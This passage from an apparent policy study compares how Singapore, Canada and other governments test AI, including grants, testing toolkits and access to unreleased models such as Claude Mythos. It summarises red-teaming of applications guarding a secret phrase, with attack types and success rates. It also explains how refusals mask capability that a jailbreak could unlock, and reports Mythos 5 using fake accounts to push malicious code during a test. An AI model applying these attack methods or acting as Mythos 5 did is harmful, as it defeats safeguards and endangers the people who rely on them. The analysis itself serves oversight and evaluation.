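In this invented case, 300 of the borrowers who repaid were under 30 and 500 were older. The model would have refused 60 of the younger group (20%) and 50 of the older group (10%). Reliable young borrowers are therefore twice as likely to be refused as reliable older ones, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not show. Other tests check whether small changes to the inputs change the predictions, and estimate how much each input influenced the predictions.

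The software puts the checklist answers and test results into a summary report that the bank can show to its board, a customer or a regulator. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so the bank judges its own result, as a company using Japan's guides does. The bank also chose the measure, and comparing overall approval rates instead might have produced a more flattering result.

This method suits models that sort or score. A chatbot writes a different answer each time, so in May 2024 IMDA released a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for language models. A company connects its model or application, chooses sets of test questions and a scoring method for each, and receives a report of the scores. Testers can also type in their own attacks. In January 2026, after a consultation in 2025, IMDA released a starter kit of voluntary guidelines that concentrates on four risks: invented facts, undesirable content,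 disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack.

### Pairing companies with outside testers

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to be live or about to go live. A firm that had neither built nor used it had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it.

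As with Japan's guides, the main reason for testing whole applications was that an application can fail even when the model inside it is sound, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Hospitals also tolerate fewer invented facts than office helpdesks do. Singapore had a practical reason too, because it develops few models of its own but its banks, hospitals and ministries use many.

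Twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff, and in 12 cases a person reviewed the output. Most participants cared about accuracy, compliance with the rules of their industry, and unsafe content. They rarely found ready-made benchmarks useful and usually had to write test questions for their own application. One participant was HTX, a government agency for public safety technology, which had built an assistant that extracts information from uploaded data. AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) concludes that a varied test set needs careful planning early on and a good way to generate artificial examples.

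Testers mainly had people or another language model grade the results. Human review was too slow for large tests, and the models' grades had to be checked against human ones. Participants also recommended testing an application's intermediate steps, because the final output may not show where an error began.

The pilot's lessons are about testing methods, since results from seventeen volunteers cannot show how reliable generative AI is in general. The pilot's rules also allowed testers who were not fully independent. Knovel Engineering, which tested HTX's assistant, was already the agency's industry partner.

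The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. IMDA staff described one case in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a Thai bank, submitted a chatbot built only to explain staff benefits. The bank expected a routine check. Testers questioned the chatbot in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English, and a mix of Thai and English. When they asked in Thai about the stock exchange, it named particular shares in a way that a reader could take as investment advice. A test of the underlying model would probably have missed this, since discussing shares is a fault only in a chatbot that should stick to staff benefits.

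Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to recognise competent testers. IMDA's foundation announced an accreditation programme in May 2026 and named the first five firms in October, including Knovel and the accounting firm PwC Singapore. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific skills, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

### Asian languages

Most published safety tests are in English and concern North American or European prejudices. In November 2024 IMDA brought 54 experts in language, society and culture from nine Asian countries to Singapore to look for bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages. The experts posed as ordinary users and did not try to trick the models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the results.

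A tester asked the model to write a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to give each a suitable name. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. These choices match local racial stereotypes, which an American tester might not have noticed.

The experts flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. The annotators accepted 67% of flagged answers in regional languages (927 of 1,380) and 49% in English (408 of 829). IMDA read this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English but warned that the testers' language skills affected the result. Part of the gap could also come from different marking standards, because annotators from each country judged the regional answers while IMDA's staff and associates judged the English ones. The percentages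 cover only answers that a tester had flagged, so they don't measure how often the models are biased in normal use.

In a second exercise in January 2026, more than 80 experts from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications, each of which held a secret phrase. An attack succeeded if the application revealed the phrase, a firmer measure of success than in the first exercise. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks into four types.

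| Type of attack | Success rate in English | Average success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the purpose of a request through wording or dialect | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spelling or text formats | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

The applications were far more secure in English against unusual text formats, but language made little difference to the last type of attack, and appeals to authority worked better in English. GovInsider's description of the applications as far more secure in English is therefore only partly right. English safeguards evidently do not carry over reliably to other languages, though these figures don't support a single ranking of languages. The applications ran on two fairly small open-weight models, so the rates may not apply to frontier models.

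The institute has continued this work with other governments, including Japan's and Canada's. The research is useful to the region and gives a small institute a subject in which larger ones are not already ahead.

### Companies that do not volunteer

Like Japan's guides, Singapore's scheme does not reach the careless companies that most need testing, and customers cannot easily tell which companies are careless unless they ask for a report. Members of Parliament have raised this repeatedly. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, an opposition member, asked what would prompt the government to turn its voluntary framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) replied that it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents, but did not say what would prompt the change.

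MDDI gave a fuller answer in July 2026, arguing that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may do and whether existing measures work. Many existing laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. For example, an employer whose software discriminates would have to answer for it under the coming Workplace Fairness Act. Guidelines can also help prepare for rules by giving regulators feedback, and the central bank and the health ministry have been working on guidelines for their sectors. In an earlier reply, in February, MDDI had also said that testing standards were still developing.

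The point about standards is reasonable, because the pilot's participants struggled to find suitable test data and a legal duty in 2025 might have locked in poor methods. The argument from existing laws is weaker, because those laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved, and no general law requires the employer to test it.

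The government may be changing its mind. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation. Airlines are required to have their aircraft inspected. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) followed in October.

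### Privacy practice or a trading hub's industrial policy

The documents from 2025 and 2026 contain evidence that data protection practice set the institute's mandate. The regional exercise moved from bias to data leakage. In a joint study with South Korea's institute, Singapore's researchers gave AI agents 12 routine office and customer service tasks and found that an agent could finish a task correctly while mishandling sensitive data. When a member of Parliament asked in October 2025 how the government would regulate agents, MDDI listed the Personal Data Protection Act first among the laws that already covered AI risks.

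The January 2026 framework for agents also extends the 2019 method. Under it, companies should identify where a person must approve an agent's action, and should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible steps without review. IMDA's October 2026 testing kit for agents applies similar documentation practices. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept within its permissions. These are much the same checks a privacy auditor would make on an employee with access to customer records.

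Industrial policy is more prominent in the stated aims. The pilot's organisers wanted to lay the foundations of "a viable assurance market", in which firms sell AI testing as a service. When IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the kit for agents, he said the ultimate objective was to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence". In his February 2026 budget speech, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore's advantage lay in using and governing AI well, not in building the largest models, and called the country a potential "trusted hub" for developing and testing AI (reported in Tech Edition, *Budget 2026 positions AI as a strategic advantage for Singapore*, 2026). Singapore is a port and financial centre that depends on business from foreign companies, so a reputation for reliable testing has commercial value.

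Industrial policy also explains why the tools are voluntary better than a general preference for soft law does. Singapore readily passes binding laws on technology when it sees a threat to public order or elections. In 2024, it banned digitally manipulated election advertising that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not. The government has relied on guidance mainly where compulsion would burden companies that it wants to adopt AI. Even the privacy commission's guidelines of July 2026 help businesses by setting out when a company may collect public personal data from the web without consent, as Computer Weekly's *Singapore spells out how personal data can be used in GenAI* (2026) reports.

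Japan's industry ministry also produced voluntary guides and a free testing tool, with little influence from the privacy regulator. This suggests that industrial policy alone can lead a country to similar tools and guidance, but the evidence is only partial, because Japan's tool came three years after AI Verify and Japanese officials have studied Singapore's approach. Data protection seems to have mattered in the details of Singapore's work, above all the attention to data leakage and the reliance on documentary proof and outside assessors. Data protection and industrial policy were never fully separate in Singapore, because the privacy commission already belonged to an agency responsible for developing the economy.

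Both are older than November 2023, so the prediction from tradition, that Singapore would build practical testing tools for companies, holds under either reading. Imitation explains the institute's title but not AI Verify, which is 18 months older than the first AI safety institutes. Weak bargaining power would also have led Singapore to test finished products, and it may have helped keep the work focused on them. But IMDA chose that course in 2022, before any government was negotiating for early access to frontier models. Agreements with Microsoft in June 2026 and Anthropic in October have since given Singapore a way into discussions about testing frontier models.

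Wong became prime minister a week before the institute was designated, and the main lines of work continued under him, as the political explanation predicted. Officials used the rogue agent incidents of mid-2026 as examples when they launched the October kit, but IMDA had already added agents to its testing scheme in July 2025.

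## Canada: safety research through public science bodies

Canada, like Singapore, had a privacy regulator working on AI before it had an AI safety institute. In April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, the federal privacy commissioner began investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT. The government had also proposed a law in 2022 that would have required companies to reduce the risks of some AI systems. This record alone would have suggested an institute that checks whether companies obey rules, with privacy as a high priority.

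Canada's second tradition, public funding of AI research, suggests a very different body. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes how the government made this funding a national strategy in 2017. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, led efforts to attract and train AI researchers and encouraged collaboration among Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR had backed Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's work on neural networks since 2004, when the approach was out of fashion. A government used to funding research this way would probably pay professors to study AI safety and hire few testers of its own. The institute that opened in November 2024 fits this prediction much better.

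### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten federal privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. The minister could have ordered audits and forced a company to stop using a system that posed a serious and imminent risk. Fines for breaking the main duties could have reached C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

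The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics also objected that the industry department, which promotes Canadian AI companies, would enforce the law through a new AI and Data Commissioner on its own staff. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, and the bill lapsed.

A voluntary code introduced in September 2023 to fill the gap until the law passed is still in place. By March 2025, 51 organisations had signed it, according to the AI Governance Tracker. The government has since turned to narrower laws. Bill C-36 would strengthen privacy rights, and Bill C-34 would place safety duties on social media and chatbots. In a 2026 consultation paper, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, the industry department asked the public whether Canada needs further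 measures, such as a way to track serious AI incidents.

### One institute, three organisations

The Canadian institute started with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year (about US$7 million), which is less than Congress gives the US centre and less than a tenth of the UK institute's funding. The Canadian institute has no power over companies. According to its official page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, its goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. The page mentions the risks of fraud and impersonation using synthetic content, and of systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight.

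Three organisations share the institute's work. An office in the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), handles policy and foreign relations. CIFAR funds research on questions that researchers propose. The National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. According to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), CIFAR's programme has C$27 million, more than half of the institute's original budget.

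In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, without saying over how many years, for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". This is about 2% of the C$2.3 billion in the strategy, which also includes C$130 million to commercialise AI research and funding for about 70 more research positions, as Swensrude (2026) reports in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*.

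### From a proposal to a grant

ISED funds CIFAR through a contribution agreement, a type of federal funding with conditions. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* record lists knowledge for policymakers and the training and retention of specialists among the expected results. CIFAR invites proposals, and a research council advises it on running the programme. The programme's two co-directors decided to start with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival.

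Researchers can apply for two main types of grant. A Catalyst Grant provides C$100,000 for one year and can support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A Solution Network brings together a larger team for two or three years and can receive up to C$700,000. In 2025 CIFAR funded ten Catalyst Grants and two Solution Networks for a total of C$2.4 million, less than a tenth of the programme's budget.

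One Catalyst Grant went to a project led by Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, CKOM reported. This matters for testing because a model's explanation for an answer may not describe what produced it. Swapping the names on job applications, as in the fairness test for Japan's guides, can expose this. If the model's stated reason for choosing an applicant is experience, but changing the name changes the choice, the explanation was incomplete.

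The second example is a Solution Network on protecting courts from synthetic content, led by Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo and York University (Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). A judge who hears a recording of a threatening phone call, for instance, needs a way to tell whether the accused said those words. The other network studies models that work less well for speakers of minority dialects.

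Eight projects funded in 2026 cover subjects such as Indigenous control over data and the certification of AI for professional work. They range much more widely than the official priorities of the UK institute or the US centre. In Canada, researchers propose the questions, and many work in law or the social sciences.

### Testing by government staff

When the institute opened, its mandate included testing models, but officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before release, according to The Logic. Much of the early government work was research. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, reports 13 projects under the agreement with the National Research Council, including work on detecting deepfakes, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and new benchmarks. Staff have also taken part in joint tests with other institutes.

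The institute's first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, appeared in July 2026. It gives advice on reporting evaluations and contains no results for any model. In one example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If testers repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. For a second model that scored 87, the same method gives a range of about 79% to 92%. The ranges overlap, so the second model may not be better. If both models were given the same questions, testers could learn more by comparing the answers one by one.

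In the spring of 2026 the government began to build a testing team. The National Research Council of Canada advertised for an *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)* to set up a laboratory, funded by the institute, that would run large-scale evaluations of frontier models. The advertisement mentioned experience with Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean testing tools, and offered a salary of C$119,688 to C$168,192, far below what leading developers pay. The post required only a basic background check, which does not give access to classified information, so the laboratory looks more like a scientific unit than a security one.

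The closing date was four days after the government launched its strategy, so the council must have planned the laboratory before the new funding became public.

Officials had also taken on a more urgent task after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In early 2026 news emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations before the attack but had not told the police. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in March that he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office, Global News (2026) reported. In April he said the institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This kind of review is closer to an audit of the company than to a model evaluation.

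### The privacy commissioners and OpenAI

The federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated OpenAI and published their findings in May 2026, three years after the investigation began. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*.

The commissioners found that OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information to train these models without valid consent. The data could include health conditions, political views and information about children. OpenAI had done too little to warn users that ChatGPT might state falsehoods about people, and it had not given everyone an easy way to see, correct or delete their data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* adds that the company had released ChatGPT without fully addressing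 privacy risks it knew about.

The four offices apply different laws and reached different conclusions. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved, because OpenAI had retired the early models and now filters personal details out of its training data. British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved, because models trained on data scraped from the internet still broke their consent rules. Quebec considered most of the issues it ruled on conditionally resolved, but not consent.

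The federal commissioner can compel a company to provide documents and testimony, which the Canadian institute cannot do. But under the current law the commissioner cannot fine a company or issue binding orders, and must go to the Federal Court to enforce a recommendation. Quebec's regulator can impose fines. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne said the investigation showed the need to modernise Canada's privacy laws.

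As in Britain, the regulators' independence and different subject matter help explain why this expertise stayed outside the institute. The federal commissioner reports to Parliament, and Alberta's office describes its commissioner as operating "independently of government". The commissioners asked whether OpenAI had a right to the data, which is a separate question from what a model can do or whether its safeguards work.

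The two subjects overlap, however. OpenAI promised the commissioners that it would test whether its models refuse to reveal the names or birth dates of public figures' children and other young relatives who are not public figures. OpenAI will run this safeguard evaluation on its own product and report its progress every quarter. The National Research Council's new laboratory could repeat the test for the commissioners, and both would remain independent. CIFAR has already funded research on how to stop models from memorising private information.

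### Grants and testing capacity

The case for funding outside science is that nobody yet has good methods for measuring many of the risks. Catherine Régis, one of the CIFAR programme's directors, told The Logic that "we really need to have solid research to guide policy". A government that hires testers before those methods exist may end up measuring the wrong things precisely. Grants also train people whom an institute or a regulator could later hire, and they cost little in a country that already has three large AI research institutes.

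Professors may also be freer than officials to publish unwelcome results. ISED wants to build up Canadian AI companies, including Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models. In December 2024, a month after the institute opened, the federal government promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing capacity, nearly five times the institute's original budget. The institute has since signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. If its staff reported a serious fault in a Cohere model, they would be criticising a company their own government had backed. A university researcher would be in a less awkward position, though CIFAR's money comes from the same department.

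Grants are a poor way to get a new model tested quickly. Inviting and judging proposals takes months, and the winners work on questions they chose themselves. Professors have no duty to test a new model the week a company releases it, and few have secure facilities for work on weapons. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the minister needed advice about one company within weeks, and he asked the institute itself.

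Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, welcomed the institute but questioned whether it would prioritise the most significant risks from the next generation of AI. The projects funded since then give some support to that concern. Dialect bias and forged evidence harm people now, but studying them would not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. CIFAR has partly addressed the concern by funding four alignment projects, at up to C$165,000 a year each, within a programme led by the UK institute (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

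The government seems to accept part of this criticism, since it has decided to build a laboratory. The laboratory will still need researchers who understand how models fail, and the grants help train them.

### Why Canada funded research first

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act may have influenced the institute's design while it was still a bill. When the institute opened in November 2024, the bill was before Parliament, and Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* listed both as part of the government's AI programme. Ministers had little reason to give the institute legal powers if a new commissioner was going to have them. The bill lapsed about eight weeks after the institute opened, too late for its failure to explain the design, and the commissioner's post was never created.

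Politics explains less of the institute's mandate than expected. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, and his government put more emphasis on the economy. Its strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). But the government kept the institute's host and its two research streams, and it promised more evaluations 15 months after Carney took office, later than we would expect if politics explained the mandate. The focus on adoption may even have helped the institute, because the strategy treats public trust as a condition for wider use of AI, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

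Neither weak bargaining power with AI developers nor imitation of Britain explains why Canada gave more than half of the money to a research programme. None of the largest developers is Canadian, which may be why the institute did little testing of frontier models at first. But Singapore and Japan also lack such companies, and their institutes produced testing tools and guides for businesses. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, first expressed interest in an institute at the Bletchley summit, so the idea probably came from Britain, but a small copy of the UK institute would have begun by hiring testers.

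Canada's research tradition best explains the choice of CIFAR. By 2024 CIFAR had run the national strategy for seven years and had close ties to the country's leading AI researchers, so giving it the money was easier than building a laboratory. Some organisations also had an interest in preserving the arrangement, as Pierson's argument would suggest. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes asked the government for another C$186 million to extend their research chairs programme to 2036, and the 2026 strategy gave them part of what they had asked for.

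The same preference was visible in September 2026, when Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to develop a safer type of AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?*, 2026). The total is three times what the Canadian institute has received in its two rounds of funding, although Germany's contribution makes an exact comparison difficult.

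## Access to unreleased models: tradition or bargaining power

Canada's government received Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 2 June 2026, about two months after the UK institute had tested it. Several governments wanted the model that spring, and they got it at different times and for different purposes. Their experiences can be compared more directly than the separate histories of the six bodies. If regulatory habits govern access, countries with similar habits should have received similar treatment. Access should instead have depended on where developers were based, the size of markets and the skill of testers if bargaining power governs it.

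### One model, six governments

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to about 50 organisations, mostly American companies, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Outside testers had already examined the model. They included unnamed "government organizations", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. The tests covered cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

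The UK institute was almost certainly one of these testers, since the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that it had early access. Its staff had the model attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the staff estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected organisation. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which The Decoder covers in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

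The US centre probably also had early access to Mythos Preview, given its agreement with Anthropic. The clearest public evidence is its July assessment of GLM-5.2, which includes scores for Mythos Preview.

European officials had less success. In April The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency had learned about the model in talks with Anthropic but could not test it. The AI Office did not answer a question about its own access. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to press the company, according to Quartz. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) named ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as the first EU body that would receive the model.

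A day later, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included the Canadian government and, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026), the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. But the American export order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check the nationality of everyone using shared cloud systems. The department lifted the restrictions within about a month, but ENISA did not gain access to Mythos 5 until September.

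The record is thinnest for Singapore. Its cybersecurity agency urged organisations on 15 April to strengthen their defences, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Cybersecurity alert in Spore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model*. Information Age cites a Financial Times list of countries in the June expansion that includes Japan, South Korea and India but not Singapore. The list was incomplete, so Singapore may have had access without announcing it.

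| Jurisdiction | First documented access to a Mythos model | Recipient | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | No exact date, probably before 7 April 2026 | US centre, among others | Evaluation and cyber defence |
| UK | By April 2026 | UK institute | Evaluation |
| Japan | 2 June 2026 | Government and financial institutions | Cyber defence |
| Canada | 2 June 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Cyber defence |
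| EU | September 2026 | ENISA | Cyber defence |
| Singapore | None | None | None |

Public evidence of an evaluation by an AI safety institute exists only for the UK and the US. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Canada's copy went to a branch of its signals intelligence agency. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) likewise describes the model as a tool for protecting Japanese systems. Anthropic's terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, which made cyber agencies the obvious recipients. Japan's institute could have done little with the model anyway, since the Cabinet Office had judged in April that the institute could not yet evaluate one.

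The UK got access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to trusted partners with some safeguards lifted, before the EU did. The UK institute tested the model in July, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). ENISA got access only on 10 September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The American export order had applied to British and EU users alike, so it cannot by itself explain the two-month gap.

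### What a tester can reach

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface without asking the developer, but the model's refusals limit what these tests reveal. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse 45 of those. A tester with the public version would record a score of 15% and might consider the model weak, even though a criminal with a good jailbreak could use it for all 60.

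A model provided before release may still refuse requests unless the developer switches off the filters around it or supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in some of its own risk research, but the system card does not mention giving it to governments. Approved partners had a version that Anthropic monitored for cyber misuse without blocking cyber requests, though Anthropic kept the filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. The UK institute had more than ordinary public access to Mythos 5 because it tested the model with the cyber safeguards off, and the US centre has tested American models without their system-level filters.

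Some testers also see a model's internal reasoning, the working notes it writes before answering. These notes can show the model treating a prompt as a possible test, which its final answer might not reveal. Access to the weights would let testers study the model's inner workings or retrain it. No developer is known to have given any of the six bodies the weights of a closed model, although all six can download open-weight models. Company documents can explain how safeguards work and which weaknesses the developer has already found.

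In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their voluntary work with the British and American bodies. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm article by Whittaker, mentions "deep system access". OpenAI said it had given the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its misuse-monitoring model. Anthropic said it had given both bodies model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents explaining the protections.

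| Body | Access before release | Reduced safeguards | Internal reasoning | Company documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
| US centre | Yes | Yes | No public evidence | Yes |
| AI Office | No public evidence | Legal power to request | Legal power to request | Yes, under the Code of Practice and by legal request |
| Japanese institute | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
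| Singaporean institute | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Canadian institute | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence | Some, from OpenAI |

An institute can obtain a company's documents without getting access to its models. Canada's institute obtained OpenAI's safety protocols after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when the company was under heavy public pressure, but there is no sign that it received an unreleased model.

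Some blanks in the table may reflect undisclosed access. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked which recent models the institute had tested before release, and the minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on this. Other governments may also withhold this information.

### Why companies share unreleased models

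Government testers can tell a company things it cannot easily find out for itself. Anthropic used the outside results on Mythos Preview in its risk assessment. The UK institute has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, so it can compare a new model with its predecessors and rivals on tests that the developer did not write. Officials also know classified facts, and without their help a company would struggle to judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons was dangerously accurate. The US centre's agreements of May 2026 allow tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

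Developers also want good relations with their home government. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the June expansion followed several weeks of work with partners, the security industry and the US government. Quartz reports that Anthropic considered US clearance a precondition for giving foreign governments access, and that Washington had blocked some earlier attempts to widen the programme. Japan's finance minister first heard about her country's access from the US treasury secretary on 12 May, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). He told her to expect access within two weeks, but it took three.

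In June the administration put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* later relayed a CNBC report that both companies needed approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

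Companies have commercial reasons as well. When Anthropic announced its agreement with Japan's institute, in a post about opening its Tokyo office, it called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business". OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. OpenAI's representative George Osborne told IAPP that the aim was to ensure European institutions and infrastructure "are properly defended". That motive is plausible, but the offer also made OpenAI look more helpful than its main competitor in a very large market.

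Fear of leaks gives developers a reason to withhold access. Each additional recipient makes it easier for someone to steal or misuse a model, and Anthropic required every new Glasswing partner to meet its security conditions. The UK institute's July test will not have reassured developers, since Mythos 5 got from the test into a real software project. Testing can also delay a launch, which is expensive when a rival may release a similar model within weeks.

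### Agreements in Japan, Singapore and Canada

Japan's institute signed its memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. The announced subjects were evaluation methods and AI trends, neither of which requires access to an unreleased model. When Japan sought access to Mythos, ministers and the ruling party negotiated for it. Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, promised cooperation to the chairman of the party's cybersecurity headquarters.

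Singapore signed a memorandum with the UK on AI safety research and testing in November 2024. Its agreements with Microsoft, in June 2026, and Anthropic, in October, came after the main negotiations over Mythos. Canada's institute has a memorandum with Cohere, and the British and Canadian governments announced an AI safety partnership in May 2024, six months before the institute opened. Neither arrangement gave Canada early access to Mythos. In April, after meeting Anthropic's executives, Canada's AI minister cited the abilities of both the institute and the cyber centre in comments to The Logic, but it was the cyber centre that received the model.

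Under the public terms of these agreements, neither the UK nor the US promises to pass on unpublished results about a company's unreleased model. Such a promise would be difficult to make, because developers share their models in confidence and might object to a third government reading the findings. The UK institute's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart covers best practices and research findings, according to AISI. The institutes could share a new way to measure hacking ability, for example, without revealing how a particular company's next model performs. Officials may share more in private, especially if their countries are intelligence allies. The UK institute published its main cyber results on Mythos Preview in April, however, so Japan and Singapore could use them without any agreement.

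### Similar habits and unequal access

Japan and Singapore have similar regulatory habits: both prefer voluntary guidance that officials develop with companies. Japan's government had Mythos by June, while Singapore has not announced that it received the model. Japan, Canada and the EU have quite different habits, yet Anthropic decided to admit all three to Glasswing within a few days of one another. Both comparisons count against tradition as an explanation of access. The second is more convincing, because Singapore may have received the model without announcing it.

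Tradition seems to have shaped how governments asked for access much more than the answer they got. The UK institute relied on its private working relationship with Anthropic. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, pointed to the legal powers that would start in August and told IAPP that "we will ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos.

Bargaining power explains access better than tradition does, but only if its parts are considered separately. The location of developers explains the privileged position of the US. Market size is a poor predictor, because ENISA waited longest of the documented recipients even though the EU's economy is larger than those of the UK, Japan and Canada combined. Anthropic was not selling Mythos to the European public, so the EU could hardly threaten its sales. European institutions also needed the model for their own defence. According to EU figures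 cited by Fortune (2026), the EU gets over 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. This dependence weakens any threat to do without American products.

The UK got early access because its testers are skilled. Its institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Staff numbers are a poor measure of this skill, since the AI Office's safety unit is larger than the US centre. Developers deciding whether a test would be useful probably care more about the tester's earlier results than about staff numbers.

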